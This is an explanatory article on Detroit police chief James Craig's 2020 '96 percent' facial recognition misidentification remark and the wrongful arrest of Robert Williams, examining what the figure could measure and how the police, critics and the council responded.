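# The Detroit police chief's 2020 statement that facial recognition misidentifies people 96 percent of the time

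## Facial recognition in Detroit and the arrest of Robert Williams, 2017 to January 2020

On 29 June 2020 James Craig, then chief of the Detroit Police Department, said that his department's facial recognition software, used by itself, would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time. The software compares a photo of a face with a database of other photos and returns the ones that look most similar. Craig spoke a few days after the public learned of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches, a crime he did not commit. A search had returned his old driver's license photo as a possible match for a shoplifter on a store's security video, and a detective had built a case on it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later helped Williams sue. According to its summary of the lawsuit, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his was the first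 publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false facial recognition match.

It is harder to tell than it seems whether the software or the people using it made that mistake, and the answer directly affects what Craig's figure could mean.

### How a police search works

A facial recognition search begins with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. An examiner enters it into software that converts the face into a numerical code and compares that code with the codes of photos in a database called the gallery. The software scores the gallery photos for similarity to the probe image and returns the highest scorers as a candidate list, with the most similar first. The Michigan State Police gallery holds mugshots and driver's license photos, including those from expired licenses, so it includes people police have never arrested.

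The top-ranked candidate is the photo with the highest score. Whenever the software returns a list, some photo ranks first, even if the gallery has never held a picture of the person on the video. In March 2019, each of the two algorithms that searched the state's gallery returned either 243 photos or none, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the sworn testimony of a state police examiner. Nearly every photo on a list that long was bound to show the wrong person.

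In the same court's *Deposition of James Craig* (2023), Craig described the steps Detroit came to follow after the software returns its "possibles." An analyst decides whether any of them is the person in the probe image. If the analyst picks one, a second analyst checks the choice, and a supervisor then agrees or disagrees. All three would have to make the same mistake for a wrong name to get through, which Craig thought highly unlikely, "at least we hope." A name they approve goes to a detective as an investigative lead, which still has to be checked and is not by itself grounds for arrest.

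People also begin the process by choosing which still to use, judging whether it is good enough and cropping it. The software codes, compares and ranks the faces in between.

### Detroit's system and its rules

Detroit detectives used facial recognition through the Michigan State Police before the city owned a system. The Detroit department's timeline dates this to 2016, but state police figures go back to 2014. Lawyers read out those figures during the *Deposition Duces Tecum of John Fennessey* (2023), the testimony of a city technology manager. State examiners processed 377 search requests from Detroit between May 2014 and July 2019. Detroit police also used the state's search tool 4,078 times from September 2014.

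The City Council approved a contract with DataWorks Plus for the city's own facial recognition system on 25 July 2017, and the chief procurement officer approved it on 4 December. The contract provided for 500,000 stored records. The company's platform runs matching algorithms made by other companies, in Detroit's case NEC and Rank One Computing. DataWorks Plus had proposed running both algorithms on each search to increase accuracy.

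The contract also included FACE Watch Plus, a product for facial recognition on real-time surveillance video. Craig testified that the department never used facial recognition for surveillance and that he could not say why the city had bought that capability. He said officers took a still from a camera's footage after a crime and searched with that.

The Detroit Police Department used facial recognition well before it had written rules for the software. *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition* (Hicks and White, 2019) advised the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department and approves its policies. According to the memorandum, the department had by then operated the system for almost two years, and the board was still considering what the policy should be. The department had sent the board a first draft on 18 January 2019,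 withdrawn it on 27 June for "technical refinements," and sent a revised version without live video on 1 August.

In the meantime the department had issued two sets of rules on its own authority, which Williams's lawyers describe in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). On 1 April 2019 the Crime Intelligence Unit, whose analysts run the searches, adopted a procedure that required examiners to assess a probe image for angle, lighting, detail and size before searching, and a second examiner to review any lead. On 9 April the department issued a training directive for all its staff, mostly about cameras on traffic lights. Its two sentences on facial recognition allowed officers to use the technology in any active criminal or homeland security investigation, including one into shoplifting, if they had reasonable suspicion that it would yield relevant information. The unit's procedure was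 much stricter, but it did not bind detectives outside the unit or require staff to apply its checks to searches that the state police ran for Detroit.

Protesters crowded into the board's meetings for weeks that year, Bridge Michigan reported in *Detroit Police opt for safety over privacy, as facial recognition approved* (2019). Craig responded by proposing to ban searches on live video and to fire officers who misused the system. The board approved the revised policy on 19 September 2019 (Samsel, *Board Approves Detroit Police's Limited Use of Facial Recognition Software*, 2019).

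That policy, Directive 307.5, took effect the same day, and the city published it as the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019). Officers may search only with a still image, and only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. First-degree home invasion means entering a home unlawfully to commit a felony, theft or assault while armed or while someone else is lawfully there. Officers may not use facial recognition to surveil the public, on live or recorded video, on mobile devices, for predictive analysis or to assess immigration status. Any violation is major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal.

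The directive also requires an examiner who finds a lead to get written sign-off from at least one other examiner and a supervisor. The report to the detective must explain how the examiner reached the conclusion and include a warning that the result is "not to be considered a positive identification of any subject." Analysts search the mugshots first and need a supervisor's approval before asking the state police for a wider search. Each week the Crime Intelligence Unit reports to the board how many searches it ran, for which crimes, and how many leads resulted.

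Hicks and White had also asked for an explicit statement that a search result does not establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Directive 307.5 did not include one. It also had no rules for the photo lineups that detectives held after a search, and it left the examiner to judge the quality of the probe image. It did not provide for any review of older searches, one of which had already led to a warrant for Williams, and Craig testified that he knew of no such review.

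### The search of March 2019

Much of what is publicly known about the Williams investigation comes from the ACLU's complaint, which presents one side's allegations. The city settled the suit in 2024 without admitting liability (*Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement*, 2024). The evidence about the search itself is better because the examiner who ran it testified under oath.

On 2 October 2018 a man took five watches from a Detroit store owned by Shinola, a maker of watches and leather goods. He was inside for two minutes. The security cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, mostly from behind, and the brim of a St. Louis Cardinals cap shaded his face. But a salesperson had talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light. Shinola reported the theft to the Wayne State University police, who passed the case to the Detroit police on 6 October, but nobody there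 worked on it for five months.

On 8 March 2019 a Detroit detective sent stills from the video to the Crime Intelligence Unit and asked for a facial recognition search. Detroit did not yet have a policy on such searches in force. An analyst forwarded the request to the Michigan State Police, where Jennifer Coulson picked it up from a shared mailbox. The state police also used a DataWorks Plus platform, which at the time ran algorithms from the same two companies, NEC and Rank One, on the state's gallery. A third search used the FBI's database.

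Coulson chose one of three stills, cropped other people out of it and changed nothing else. She considered the probe image suitable. Rejecting it would have ended the search, so this was the first chance to prevent the error. Craig later called the image blurry.

The NEC and Rank One algorithms each returned 243 photos, and the FBI search returned nothing. Williams was ninth on the Rank One list and did not appear on the NEC list.

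Coulson then did a morphological comparison, going through the photos one by one and checking each facial feature against the probe image. She normally looked at about the first 25 candidates if the probe image was sharp and up to 150 if it was poor, but she could not remember how many she looked at that day. In Williams's photo she liked the placement of the features, the tip and root of the nose, the shape of the nostrils, the lips, the pattern of the facial hair and the spacing of the eyes, among other things. She did not use the similarity scores, though they appeared directly under the photos.

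The false match to Williams was a human judgment about a bad picture. The Rank One algorithm had placed eight photos above his, and the NEC algorithm had left him out of its first 243 results. A person picked him from ninth place on the Rank One list. The software did put an innocent man's photo in front of her, but a list that long was bound to include many innocent people. According to the complaint, Detroit officers later admitted that "the computer got it wrong," which is at best half of what happened.

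The search results gave two reasons to doubt the match, and no procedure required anyone to act on either. First, the two algorithms disagreed. Running both can improve accuracy only if someone compares their results, but when a lawyer asked Coulson what she had done with the knowledge that Williams was missing from the NEC list, she replied, "Nothing." Second, the matching photo came from an expired license. Coulson testified that she did not know whether it was current and had not checked. The state also had a newer license photo of Williams, which according to the ACLU had not come up as a likely match. If Williams had been the thief, the newer photo would probably have matched reasonably well too, but a change in age or appearance can explain a gap, so this is weaker evidence against the match than his absence from the NEC list.

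Coulson emailed her lead report, with the probe image and the photo of Williams, to her supervisor's supervisor, who agreed with it. Coulson did not send the candidate lists or her notes on the comparison. This made the review much less independent than it might seem, because the reviewer could judge whether the two faces looked alike but could not see from what Coulson had sent that eight other photos had scored higher, or that one algorithm had not returned Williams.

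The report reached Detroit on 11 March 2019. It carried a prominent warning that it was "an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest." It did not include a similarity score or the other candidates, and nobody from the Detroit police asked Coulson for them.

### From lead to warrant

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case on 14 May 2019. By then the Crime Intelligence Unit's April procedure, which included a quality check and a second examiner, was in force, but it did not require the unit to review leads from before April. Bussa had not been trained in how facial recognition works, according to the ACLU, and since becoming a detective he had not been trained in how to run a lineup or draft a warrant request.

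He did try to reach people who had been in the store. On 3 June a Shinola representative told him the company did not want to force its employees to appear in court, and a lineup he had planned with an employee on 18 June never took place. The salesperson who had spoken with the thief therefore never looked at a picture of Williams. This was probably the most valuable check the investigation missed, because the salesperson had information that was not in the video.

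Instead Bussa turned to a contractor who handled loss prevention for Shinola. She had not been in the store on the day of the theft and had seen the thief only on the same footage the police had. On 30 July 2019 she viewed a six-photo lineup that included Williams's current license photo. Another detective had told her beforehand that facial recognition had produced a match. She compared the photos with a still she had brought from the video and picked Williams, while Bussa, who knew which man was the suspect, stood a few feet away.

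The lineup added no independent evidence. Williams was a suspect only because an examiner thought his photo resembled a frame of the video. In the lineup, someone else made the same comparison by choosing which of six photos best resembled the video. The five fillers had not come from a search for lookalikes, so a man whom the search had selected for his resemblance would be the most likely pick even if he was innocent.

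Bussa also did not find out where Williams was at the time of the theft. Williams was driving home from work, outside Detroit, and according to the complaint even a basic inquiry would have shown this.

Bussa wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day. In it he reported that facial recognition "came back with a hit" for Williams and that the contractor had identified him from six photos. The ACLU alleges that he left out the following:

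- The contractor was not an eyewitness, knew about the facial recognition result and had looked at a still during the lineup.
- He had tried and failed to arrange a lineup with people who were in the store.
- The probe image was dark and blurry, and the matching photo came from an expired license.
- He suspected the same thief of other store thefts, and the evidence from those, including a license plate, did not point to Williams.

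Craig has given two accounts of the most important omission. In July 2020 he told the Board of Police Commissioners that the request did not disclose that the contractor was not a direct witness. Christopher Graveline, another police official, said much the same at that meeting. In his 2023 deposition, Craig testified that the detective had disclosed this in his report. The earlier account is closer to the events and has Graveline's support, but Craig had looked at an investigator's report before he testified, so the question is not fully settled.

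Three more people could have stopped the case. None of Bussa's own supervisors was in the office, so a timekeeping sergeant with no investigative experience approved the warrant request. The Wayne County prosecutor's office authorized it on 24 August 2019, and the next day a magistrate issued a warrant for first-degree retail fraud. Bussa had not sent the prosecutor or the magistrate the video, which showed little of the thief's face.

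### The arrest

The police did not act on the warrant for more than four months. During that time, Directive 307.5 took effect, and the department could no longer run facial recognition searches for nonviolent thefts. The warrant stayed valid because no one was looking for existing cases that relied on searches the directive no longer allowed.

On 9 January 2020, Detroit officers called Williams at work and told him to come to the police station, but would not say why. He thought the call was a prank. Officers waited outside his house in the Detroit suburb of Farmington Hills, and when he came home at about 5:20 p.m., they handcuffed him in the driveway in front of his wife and his daughters, aged five and two. He learned from the warrant that the charge was theft, but not what he was accused of stealing. The officers took him to the Detroit Detention Center, where he lay on a concrete slab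 that night and, according to the complaint, did not sleep.

The next day, after Williams pleaded not guilty by video, two detectives questioned him about thefts from several stores. One showed him a still from the Shinola footage. Williams held it up beside his face and told them it was not him. According to the ACLU, the detectives saw that he was right. No one in the investigation had compared the picture with Williams in person before then. The comparison took a few minutes, and detectives could have made it by interviewing him before the arrest.

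The detectives told Williams they had no authority to release him. He went back to a cell for about eight more hours, then left on a personal bond some 30 hours after his arrest, with the charge still pending. On 23 January 2020 the Wayne County prosecutor's office dropped the case without prejudice, which left it free to charge him again.

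## What Craig said on 29 June 2020 and what the 96 percent measured

The case against Williams ended in January 2020 and drew no public attention for five months. On 24 June the ACLU of Michigan filed a complaint against the Detroit police. Gizmodo Australia reported that the complaint went to the Board of Police Commissioners and asked for a public apology. The New York Times told Williams's story the same week.

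Craig apologized the next day. *‘Shoddy investigative work’* (Kelly, 2020) reported that he blamed the detectives and a lack of oversight, said he was considering discipline, and stood by the software. To show its value, he cited a 2019 triple shooting in which it had helped police find the suspect. He called critics' account "a mischaracterization of how we use it" in FOX 2 Detroit's *Accuracy of DPD facial recognition tech under fire after ACLU complaint*.

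Craig gave the 96 percent figure the following Monday, 29 June, at what the press described only as a public meeting. It was probably a session of the City Council's Public Health and Safety Committee. At Craig's deposition in March 2023, a lawyer for Williams asked about remarks he had made to that committee about the case in June 2020. Craig did not remember them but did not deny making them.

Vice (2020) quoted Craig as saying that if the department used only the software, "we would not solve the case 95-97 percent of the time." He added that this would be the case "if we relied totally on the software, which would be against our current policy." He then restated the point, saying that if officers had nothing else to go on, "I would say 96 percent of the time it would misidentify."

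The condition was accurate. Craig's figure described using the software without human review, which his own department had banned, since Directive 307.5 required human review of every lead. Relying on the software alone also wasn't what went wrong in the Williams case, because neither algorithm had ranked him first.

Headlines left out the condition and presented the number as a plain failure rate, as in Gilbert's *Facial-recognition software fails to correctly identify people '96% of the time'* (2020) and a Techdirt headline (2020) that had Craig calling the software wrong 96 percent of the time. Four years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cited it as Craig's estimate of how often the technology would misidentify people, also without the condition.

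Craig did say that the software would misidentify people 96 percent of the time, and Techdirt and Vice both printed his condition further down in their articles. Both also raised serious concerns. Techdirt asked why a department would keep a tool that added so little to its investigations, and Vice warned that a wrong match can lead police to question an innocent person even if nobody makes an arrest.

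Craig repeated the claim on 9 July without giving a number. According to a transcript from the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners (2020), he complained that television had cut his earlier interviews into sound bites. He then said that anyone relying solely on facial recognition faced "a high probability that it's going to misidentify," and that trained analysts therefore had to be involved.

### What Craig had told Congress

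Craig had made much the same defense in the *Statement of Chief James Craig, Detroit Police Department* (2019), written for a House committee hearing on 15 January 2020. The document is dated 15 January 2019, but it describes arrests from later that year. Williams had left custody five days before the hearing. Craig later testified that he probably first heard of the case only after Williams complained.

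The statement described facial recognition as a faster way to look through mugshots. Craig wrote that the department could not get a warrant "off a facial recognition match alone," and he listed five violent crimes in which a search had helped to identify a suspect. He acknowledged that the algorithms could be improved, but said that because of the three-step approval process, analysts "only forward approximately 30% of facial recognition leads." He told Congress that this ensured investigators were pursuing real matches and not false positives.

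So Craig held the same position in June as in January, that the software makes suggestions and people decide. In June he added a figure for how badly the software would do alone. The January statement had given a figure for the human part of the process, though its wording was loose. It most naturally means that about three searches in ten ended with an analyst sending a name to a detective. Even on that reading, the figure doesn't show how often the name was right.

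### What the figure could mean

Craig's 96 percent figure was an estimate with no known dataset behind it. He cited no data, introduced the number with "I would say," and had given a range a moment earlier. DataWorks Plus could not have supplied the figure, because the company kept no statistics on accuracy in real-world use, according to Todd Pastorini, a general manager there who spoke to Vice.

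He most probably meant that the top-ranked candidate is usually the wrong person, which is how he explained his public statements in the deposition. He testified that if police rely on the technology alone, the first photograph will more than likely not show the right person. He said it had done so "maybe in a couple of rare instances." He also said that he and his colleagues had known this when the department was deciding whether to buy a system.

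Craig gave this explanation three years later, in a lawsuit that named him as a defendant, and he stressed that he was not an analyst. The phrase he kept using under oath, "more times than not," is also a much weaker claim than 96 percent. But the explanation fits what he said in 2020, and the vendor did not dispute it. Pastorini said that he understood the chief's comment and that many people unfortunately did not. He explained that the software "does not bring back a single candidate" but hundreds, much as a fingerprint system does.

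Craig's other sentence was about solving cases, and a search can find the right person without the case being solved. One of the five successes in his statement to Congress was a knife robbery in which police arrested and charged a man the day after the crime, but the case collapsed because the victim refused to go on with it.

The closest thing to data on this came from Captain Aric Tosqui, who spoke alongside Craig. Tosqui said that the department had used the technology in 185 cases, and that in the majority of them the detective reported back that the match was not useful. If Craig's range applied to those cases, searches would have solved between six and nine of them. Tosqui's "majority" is consistent with that, but also with 90 useful matches. A correct match can also be of no use, for instance if the detective already had the name. These searches had presumably gone through analysts,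 while Craig was talking about searches without any.

It is also unclear which cases the 185 included. The state police alone had processed 377 requests from Detroit by July 2019. Tosqui may have counted only searches on the city's own system.

A software tester would take "misidentify" to mean a false match rate, which the 96 percent figure does not measure. For database searches, that rate is how often the software reports a match for someone whose photo is not in the database. Normally the software shows only candidates above a certain similarity score, which limits false matches. Without that threshold, it fills the list whatever the scores are. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) quotes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, as saying that a system that always returns a set number of candidates has a false positive rate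 of 100 percent, because a search for someone who is not in the database still produces names.

King also worked out what share of a candidate list is wrong. The state police system returned 243 photos. If nobody appears twice, at most one shows the right person, so at least 242, or 99.6 percent, are wrong.

In 2023 Craig spoke of shorter lists, with "maybe 20 or more" possible matches, and at another point 30. If one photo on the list is right, 95 percent of the photos on a list of 20 are wrong, and almost 97 percent on a list of 30. Craig gave the same range in June 2020. This may be a coincidence, since he never described such a calculation, and the share of wrong photos has little to do with solving cases. But if his number came from this calculation, the 96 percent measured the length of the list, not the quality of the software.

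The 96 percent figure cannot be the share of arrests that were wrong. Craig was describing a procedure that Detroit did not use to make arrests, and neither he nor Tosqui said how many searches had led to an arrest. Nobody knew the true share. Williams's was the only publicly known wrongful arrest of this kind by then, but that is weak evidence that there were few, because his became known only after he and the ACLU complained.

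### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that police run 100 searches. In 4 of them, the software ranks the right person first. In 20 more, he is lower on the list and an analyst finds him. In the other 76, nobody finds him, because his photo is not in the gallery, the software ranked him too low, or the analyst overlooked him.

The top-ranked candidate is then wrong 96 times out of 100, as Craig said. Yet the searches produce 24 correct leads, six times as many as the software would alone. The number of innocent people the police look at depends on what the analyst does with the other 76 searches.

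| How police choose a name | Correct leads | Innocent people named |
|---|---|---|
| They always take the top-ranked candidate | 4 | 96 |
| The analyst names nobody in the other 76 | 24 | 0 |
| The analyst names a lookalike in 6 of the 76 | 24 | 6 |
| The analyst names a lookalike in all 76 | 24 | 76 |

The top row shows the practice Craig was warning against. It leaves 96 cases unsolved and misidentifies 96 people, which fits both of his sentences. In the row with six lookalikes, 100 searches produce 30 leads, the share he had reported to Congress, and one lead in five points to an innocent person. But 30 leads could just as well include 2 innocent people or 20.

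The search that led to Williams belongs among the 76. The analyst did not find the thief, and she sent a name anyway.

Craig's case for the technology therefore depends on how well analysts handle those searches, and he had no measurement of that either. In 2023 he testified that when the department made a match, "generally it was the right match," and that he had received no reports of analysts getting one wrong. His testimony and Tosqui's account can both be true only if detectives often received the right name but couldn't use it.

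### Why NIST's results look so different

NIST has tested facial recognition algorithms for more than two decades, and its error rates are far below Craig's 96 percent. In 2020 PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* cited a NIST review that found leading algorithms more than 99 percent accurate at matching high-quality head shots to a database of similar photos. By May 2023, according to King, the best had reached 99.99 percent accuracy under ideal conditions, in a gallery of 12 million mugshots.

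An algorithm could score that well with NIST and still put the wrong person first in most of a police department's searches.

One reason is that an accuracy figure of this kind measures how often the software finds people whose photos are in the gallery. Police do not know whether the person they want is in theirs. If half of the people they search for are missing from it, even a perfect algorithm will put the wrong person first in half of all searches. This must have mattered in Detroit, where analysts had to search the mugshots first, because anyone police had never arrested was likely to be missing from those.

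The other main reason is the quality of the pictures. King, whom Williams's lawyers hired as an expert, had spent years running research for US intelligence agencies on recognizing faces in poor images. In the Williams probe image, he measured about 17 to 20 pixels between the centers of the eyes, a standard gauge of how much detail a face photo holds. The average was 113 pixels in NIST's mugshots and 38 in its webcam pictures. King knew of no large-scale test on images as small as the one the state police used. Vendors had told him they could get reliable results at 35 pixels if the light, angle and everything else were nearly ideal, and that the risk of a false match rose significantly below that.

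King also explained that a modern algorithm takes in face images of a fixed size, which he estimated at 70 to 90 pixels a side for commercial products. The face in the probe image was about 43 by 44 pixels. The software has to enlarge such a picture by estimating the missing pixels from their neighbors. As real detail disappears, the score for the right person falls until it is close to the highest scores for strangers. The software still ranks everyone, but the right person no longer stands out. Shadows and a cap brim make this worse.

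A bigger gallery also makes misidentification more likely, because it holds more lookalikes. The state's gallery had about 49 million photos, four times as many as the NIST gallery that King used for comparison. The state's algorithms were also not the newest. King dated Rank One's to about 2018 and NEC's to about 2011, and he doubted that NEC's could process such a poor image with any accuracy.

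This is a problem for Craig's argument that analysts make up for the software's weakness, because they have to work from the same picture. The state examiner had rated the image "poor" and marked eight of the 13 features on her form as at least partly hidden. King cited a 2010 classification by the researchers Klare and Jain, under which a face with fewer than 30 pixels between the eyes shows little beyond skin tone, gender and general appearance. He thought it highly unlikely that an analyst could make a positive identification from the Williams image. An analyst working from a bad picture may be guessing too. Human review helps most when the picture is good but the software has ranked the right person too low.

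On 29 June, Craig called the footage "a horrible video" and said it would never have got through under the new policy. When Williams's lawyer asked him in 2023 which policy barred blurry images, Craig could not say. He said it might only have been a discussion and added, "maybe I misspoke." The analyst decided whether to use an image.

Many of Detroit's probe images were probably better than that one. The department ran 70 searches in 2020 up to 22 June, according to its own figures reported by Vice, and 31 of them used pictures from social media while only 18 used pictures from security cameras. People usually post photos in which others can recognize them, so an algorithm should do fairly well with these if the person is in the gallery. Either a large share of the people police were looking for were missing from the gallery, or the top-ranked candidate was wrong less often than Craig's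 estimate of 96 percent.

Detroit could have settled the question by testing the system on its own images. NIST had suggested in December 2019 that owners do this, advising that "it is incumbent upon the system owner to know their algorithm." Detroit would have needed past probe images of people whose identity it had since confirmed, and could then have counted how often the right person came first, how often he came lower on the list, and how often analysts named someone else.

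## How activists, the council and the police department responded in 2020

Most of the arguments that critics made in the summer of 2020 predated Craig's statement. Civil rights groups, a member of Congress and the county prosecutor had objected to facial recognition in 2019, and the ACLU filed its complaint for Williams five days before Craig spoke. After his statement, critics could also cite a figure from the police chief himself.

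### Objections before Craig's remark

In a July 2019 statement, the chair of the Board of Police Commissioners opposed facial recognition but conceded that some members would disagree (Detroit Board of Police Commissioners, 2019). According to the ACLU of Michigan, the board approved Directive 307.5 that September by 8 votes to 3, without public comment. The ACLU and a coalition of local civil rights groups had urged the board to reject the technology in any form. Rodd Monts, the ACLU's campaign outreach coordinator, said the vote put everyone's privacy at risk, damaged residents' trust in the police and would probably affect people of color most.

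Rashida Tlaib, a Democratic member of Congress from Detroit, had told the police on Twitter in August 2019 to rethink facial recognition, which she described with an expletive (*The Hill's Rashida Tlaib and Detroit police get in Twitter spat*). Craig invited her to see the system. On her tour in October, The Daily Signal reported, she said the analysts who check the software's results should be African Americans, because other people "think African Americans all look the same." Craig, who is Black, relied on those analysts in his defense of the technology. He defended their professionalism and said people would have called for his resignation if he had made such a remark.

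Wayne County Prosecutor Kym Worthy also doubted the technology. She said in Michigan Public's *Detroit Police arrested a man based on facial recognition* (2020) that the police asked her to adopt their policy in the summer of 2019 and that she refused, citing studies that found the software unreliable, especially for people of color. Her office began requiring a supervisor's review and other evidence in any case that used it. Worthy said the Williams case predated that rule, but she apologized and said her office should not have issued the charge based on the police investigation it received.

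In the ACLU's June 2020 complaint, Phil Mayor, a lawyer for Williams, blamed "flawed and racist technology" as well as incompetent police work. He asked the department to stop using facial recognition in investigations, apologize, remove Williams's photo from its databases and hand over the case files. Mayor also argued that the technology was dangerous even when it worked, because police could use it to identify protesters.

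Mayor also criticized the human checks. In Hour Detroit's *A Local Case Amplifies Opposition To Facial Recognition Technology*, he said it was "a joke" to treat a photo lineup as an investigation of a match. He called facial recognition a "high-tech stop-and-frisk," after the police practice of stopping and searching people on the street.

### What critics made of the figure

In a statement that Gizmodo Australia reported, the ACLU treated Craig's remark as an admission that the technology does not work. On 10 July the ACLU (2020) wrote that Craig had admitted to a "96 percent error rate," leaving out the condition he had attached to the figure.

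But the ACLU was also arguing that the human checks had failed, and that morning the Detroit Free Press had reported more evidence of this, the wrongful arrest of a second man, Michael Oliver. Dan Korobkin, the legal director of the ACLU of Michigan, called the new policy "a fig leaf" and said police should not need a policy to know that they must investigate before arresting someone. He wanted police and prosecutors across the country to review every case that involved the technology and notify the people they had charged.

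By September the press was repeating the figure in several versions. BridgeDetroit wrote that the software correctly identified a suspect "on its initial findings" 4 percent of the time, which was close to what Craig probably meant. *Detroit facial recognition here to stay; City Council votes to extend contract* (Ikonomova, 2020) said that 96 percent of the system's potential matches were wrong. Vice's *Detroit Extends Contract of Facial Recognition Program That Doesn’t Work* said that the software misidentified nearly every face it analyzed.

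David LeValley, one of Craig's senior officers, said it was misleading to call the technology 4 percent accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Detroit City Council greenlights $200,000 facial recognition contract*. He said 4 percent was roughly how often police would be right if they took the first of the about 50 images the software ranked. Craig gave the same explanation under oath in 2023. LeValley's remark makes that explanation more credible because he made it three months after Craig's 2020 statement and before Williams sued, but he gave no data to support it.

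### Two separate racial problems

Tawana Petty, who directed the Data Justice Program at the Detroit Community Technology Project, told the City Council in September 2020 that Detroit had used facial recognition "against Black residents" while predominantly white cities were banning it. Councilmember Raquel Castañeda-López objected that studies had repeatedly found the software itself biased. Petty made that point too, but how often the software misidentifies people is a separate question from whom the police search for.

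Vice found in the department's own reports that 68 of the 70 facial recognition searches from January to 22 June 2020 used an image of a Black person. The reports listed the other two as "U," probably for unidentified.

Detroit's population is nearly 80 percent Black, so about 56 of the 70 searches would have been for Black people if they had matched the population. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If each search had an 80 percent chance of being for a Black person, 68 or more of the 70 would be for Black people less than once in 30,000 times.

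The skew toward Black suspects does not prove that analysts or detectives singled them out. The department was supposed to search only for suspects in violent crimes and home invasions, so the best comparison would be with everyone suspected of those crimes, but the published figures do not include them. The sources of the photos may also matter. Critics pointed to Project Green Light, a program in which Detroit businesses pay for cameras that police can watch live. But only about a quarter of the photos came from security cameras, so camera placement can explain at most part of the skew.

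According to StateScoop's *Facial recognition software tallies second wrongful arrest*, NIST reported in December 2019 that some algorithms misidentified Asian and Black people 100 times more often than white people. Williams cited the finding in a Washington Post op-ed the week before Craig spoke and asked why police could use technology that "obviously doesn't work."

The hundredfold gap was the top of a range, and it came from tests in which software was used to check whether two photos show the same person. Police searches compare one photo with a whole gallery. For those searches, NIST found higher false match rates for Black women, though not with every algorithm. Its results describe the software of 2019, so they are a better guide to the older algorithms that the state police used in the Williams case than to newer ones. NIST had measured higher overall accuracy by 2023, but that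 does not show whether the gap between groups has closed.

Police may search for Black people more often, and the software may make more errors on Black people, but either problem can exist without the other. If one search in ten produces a false lead regardless of race, and police run 97 of every 100 searches for Black people, nearly all of the innocent people they name will be Black. If police search equally often for Black and white people, but false leads are twice as common for Black people, two-thirds of the innocent people they name will be Black. A fairer algorithm would solve only the second problem. Detroit may have had both, and each would have made the other worse.

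Detroit's figures could not show whether its software made more mistakes with Black faces, because at most two searches were for people who were not Black. Craig's 96 percent figure could not show this either, because he did not break it down by race.

### The department's defense

The department blamed the detectives and said its new rules would prevent a repeat. On 9 July 2020, Craig told the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners that the Williams case was "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and that he would not accept commanders who did not know what was happening in their own precincts. He said the arrest would not have happened if the policy the board adopted ten months earlier had been in place.

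Assistant Chief James White, who later became chief, wrote in a memo dated the same day that the current directive "prevents any similar case to occur in the future." The city's top lawyer, Lawrence Garcia, told the board that the city would be "conceding liability," but the city settled four years later without admitting liability.

Craig was only partly right about the timing. The search and the warrant came before the policy, but the policy had been in force for almost four months when officers arrested Williams. Vice wrongly reported that the arrest came before the policy. The policy did not prevent the arrest because, as far as Craig knew, no one had reviewed the earlier searches.

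He was right that the rules no longer allowed officers to request such a search, because the crime was a theft. If the theft had happened a year later and the department had followed its rules, it would not have made this mistake with Williams.

That protection depended on the type of crime, however, not on the quality of the evidence. At Craig's deposition in 2023, Williams's lawyer asked whether the same false match could have happened under the new policy if the thief had shown a gun, which would have made the crime a robbery. Craig said he believed Detroit's reviewers would have stopped it, but he could not speak for the state police.

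Detroit's own software searched only mugshots, LeValley said in Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council passes police facial recognition contract* (2020), but investigators could still turn to the state police, who had a much larger gallery. This exception was significant because the state police had found the match to Williams, and a second review there had not caught the mistake.

Craig had told the board about two other safeguards, but he could not support either under questioning. The first was a supposed ban on blurry images, which he later could not trace to any policy. The second concerned lineups. Craig said it would now be a "direct violation of policy" to rely on someone who had not witnessed the crime, as Detective Donald Bussa had done in the photo lineup, but Directive 307.5 has no rules on lineups. When the lawyer pressed him, Craig said that he might have misspoken about this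 too, and that his objection to the witness had been a "personal judgment call."

White's own account of the investigation also weakened his conclusion. He told the board that detectives should have checked whether Williams had the opportunity to commit the crime, for example by finding out whether he was at work, and that they had broken the department's existing policy on investigations by not doing so. If detectives had ignored an existing rule, they might ignore a new one too.

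Ikonomova similarly reported that the limit to violent crimes had already been standard procedure in 2018 and 2019, and that detectives had not followed it. It is doubtful that this limit existed, because the department's April 2019 training directive allowed searches in any active criminal investigation. If it did exist, the department had either not written it down or contradicted it.

The department could justifiably say that its policy ruled out a search like the one in March 2019, but not that it would prevent all similar arrests. A bad picture, an analyst's wrong choice and a worthless lineup could still have led police to jail an innocent person for robbery.

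### Who was disciplined

Tarrant (2024), in *Expert Report of Perry Tarrant*, lists an internal affairs notice about the case dated 1 July 2020, two days after Craig gave his figure. The known penalties fell on one detective and two supervisors. Williams's lawyers showed Craig the documents at his deposition:

- Levan Adams, the detective in charge of the case before Bussa, received an official reprimand.
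- Lieutenant Barbara Kozloff received a two-day suspension for neglect of duty, in a notice dated January 2021.
- Captain Rodney Cox, who commanded the Third Precinct, lost his rank in November 2020 and became a lieutenant. He also received a notice of discipline for neglect of duty in January 2021.

Craig testified that he had demoted Cox for a series of failures, not solely for the Williams case. He did not recall whether Bussa had been disciplined, and none of the disciplinary papers the lawyers showed him concerned Bussa. He said he should have been less critical of Bussa, who was new to the job, and that the larger failure lay with supervisors and managers.

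### The contract vote

The council was due to vote in June 2020 on extending the contract with DataWorks Plus, but postponed the vote amid public protest, saying the police needed to discuss the technology with residents first. The first contract expired in July, and the police kept using the software. Meanwhile, Vice reported that some council members were pushing for a ban.

On 29 September 2020 the council voted 6 to 3 to approve the new contract, which provided $219,984 for maintenance and upgrades from 1 October 2020 to 30 September 2022. Council President Brenda Jones, President Pro Tem Mary Sheffield and Castañeda-López voted no. About 30 people had spoken against the contract. Detroit Will Breathe, a coalition that had been marching against police brutality since the killing of George Floyd, drove a caravan of ten cars past the home of Councilmember Andre Spivey, who voted yes.

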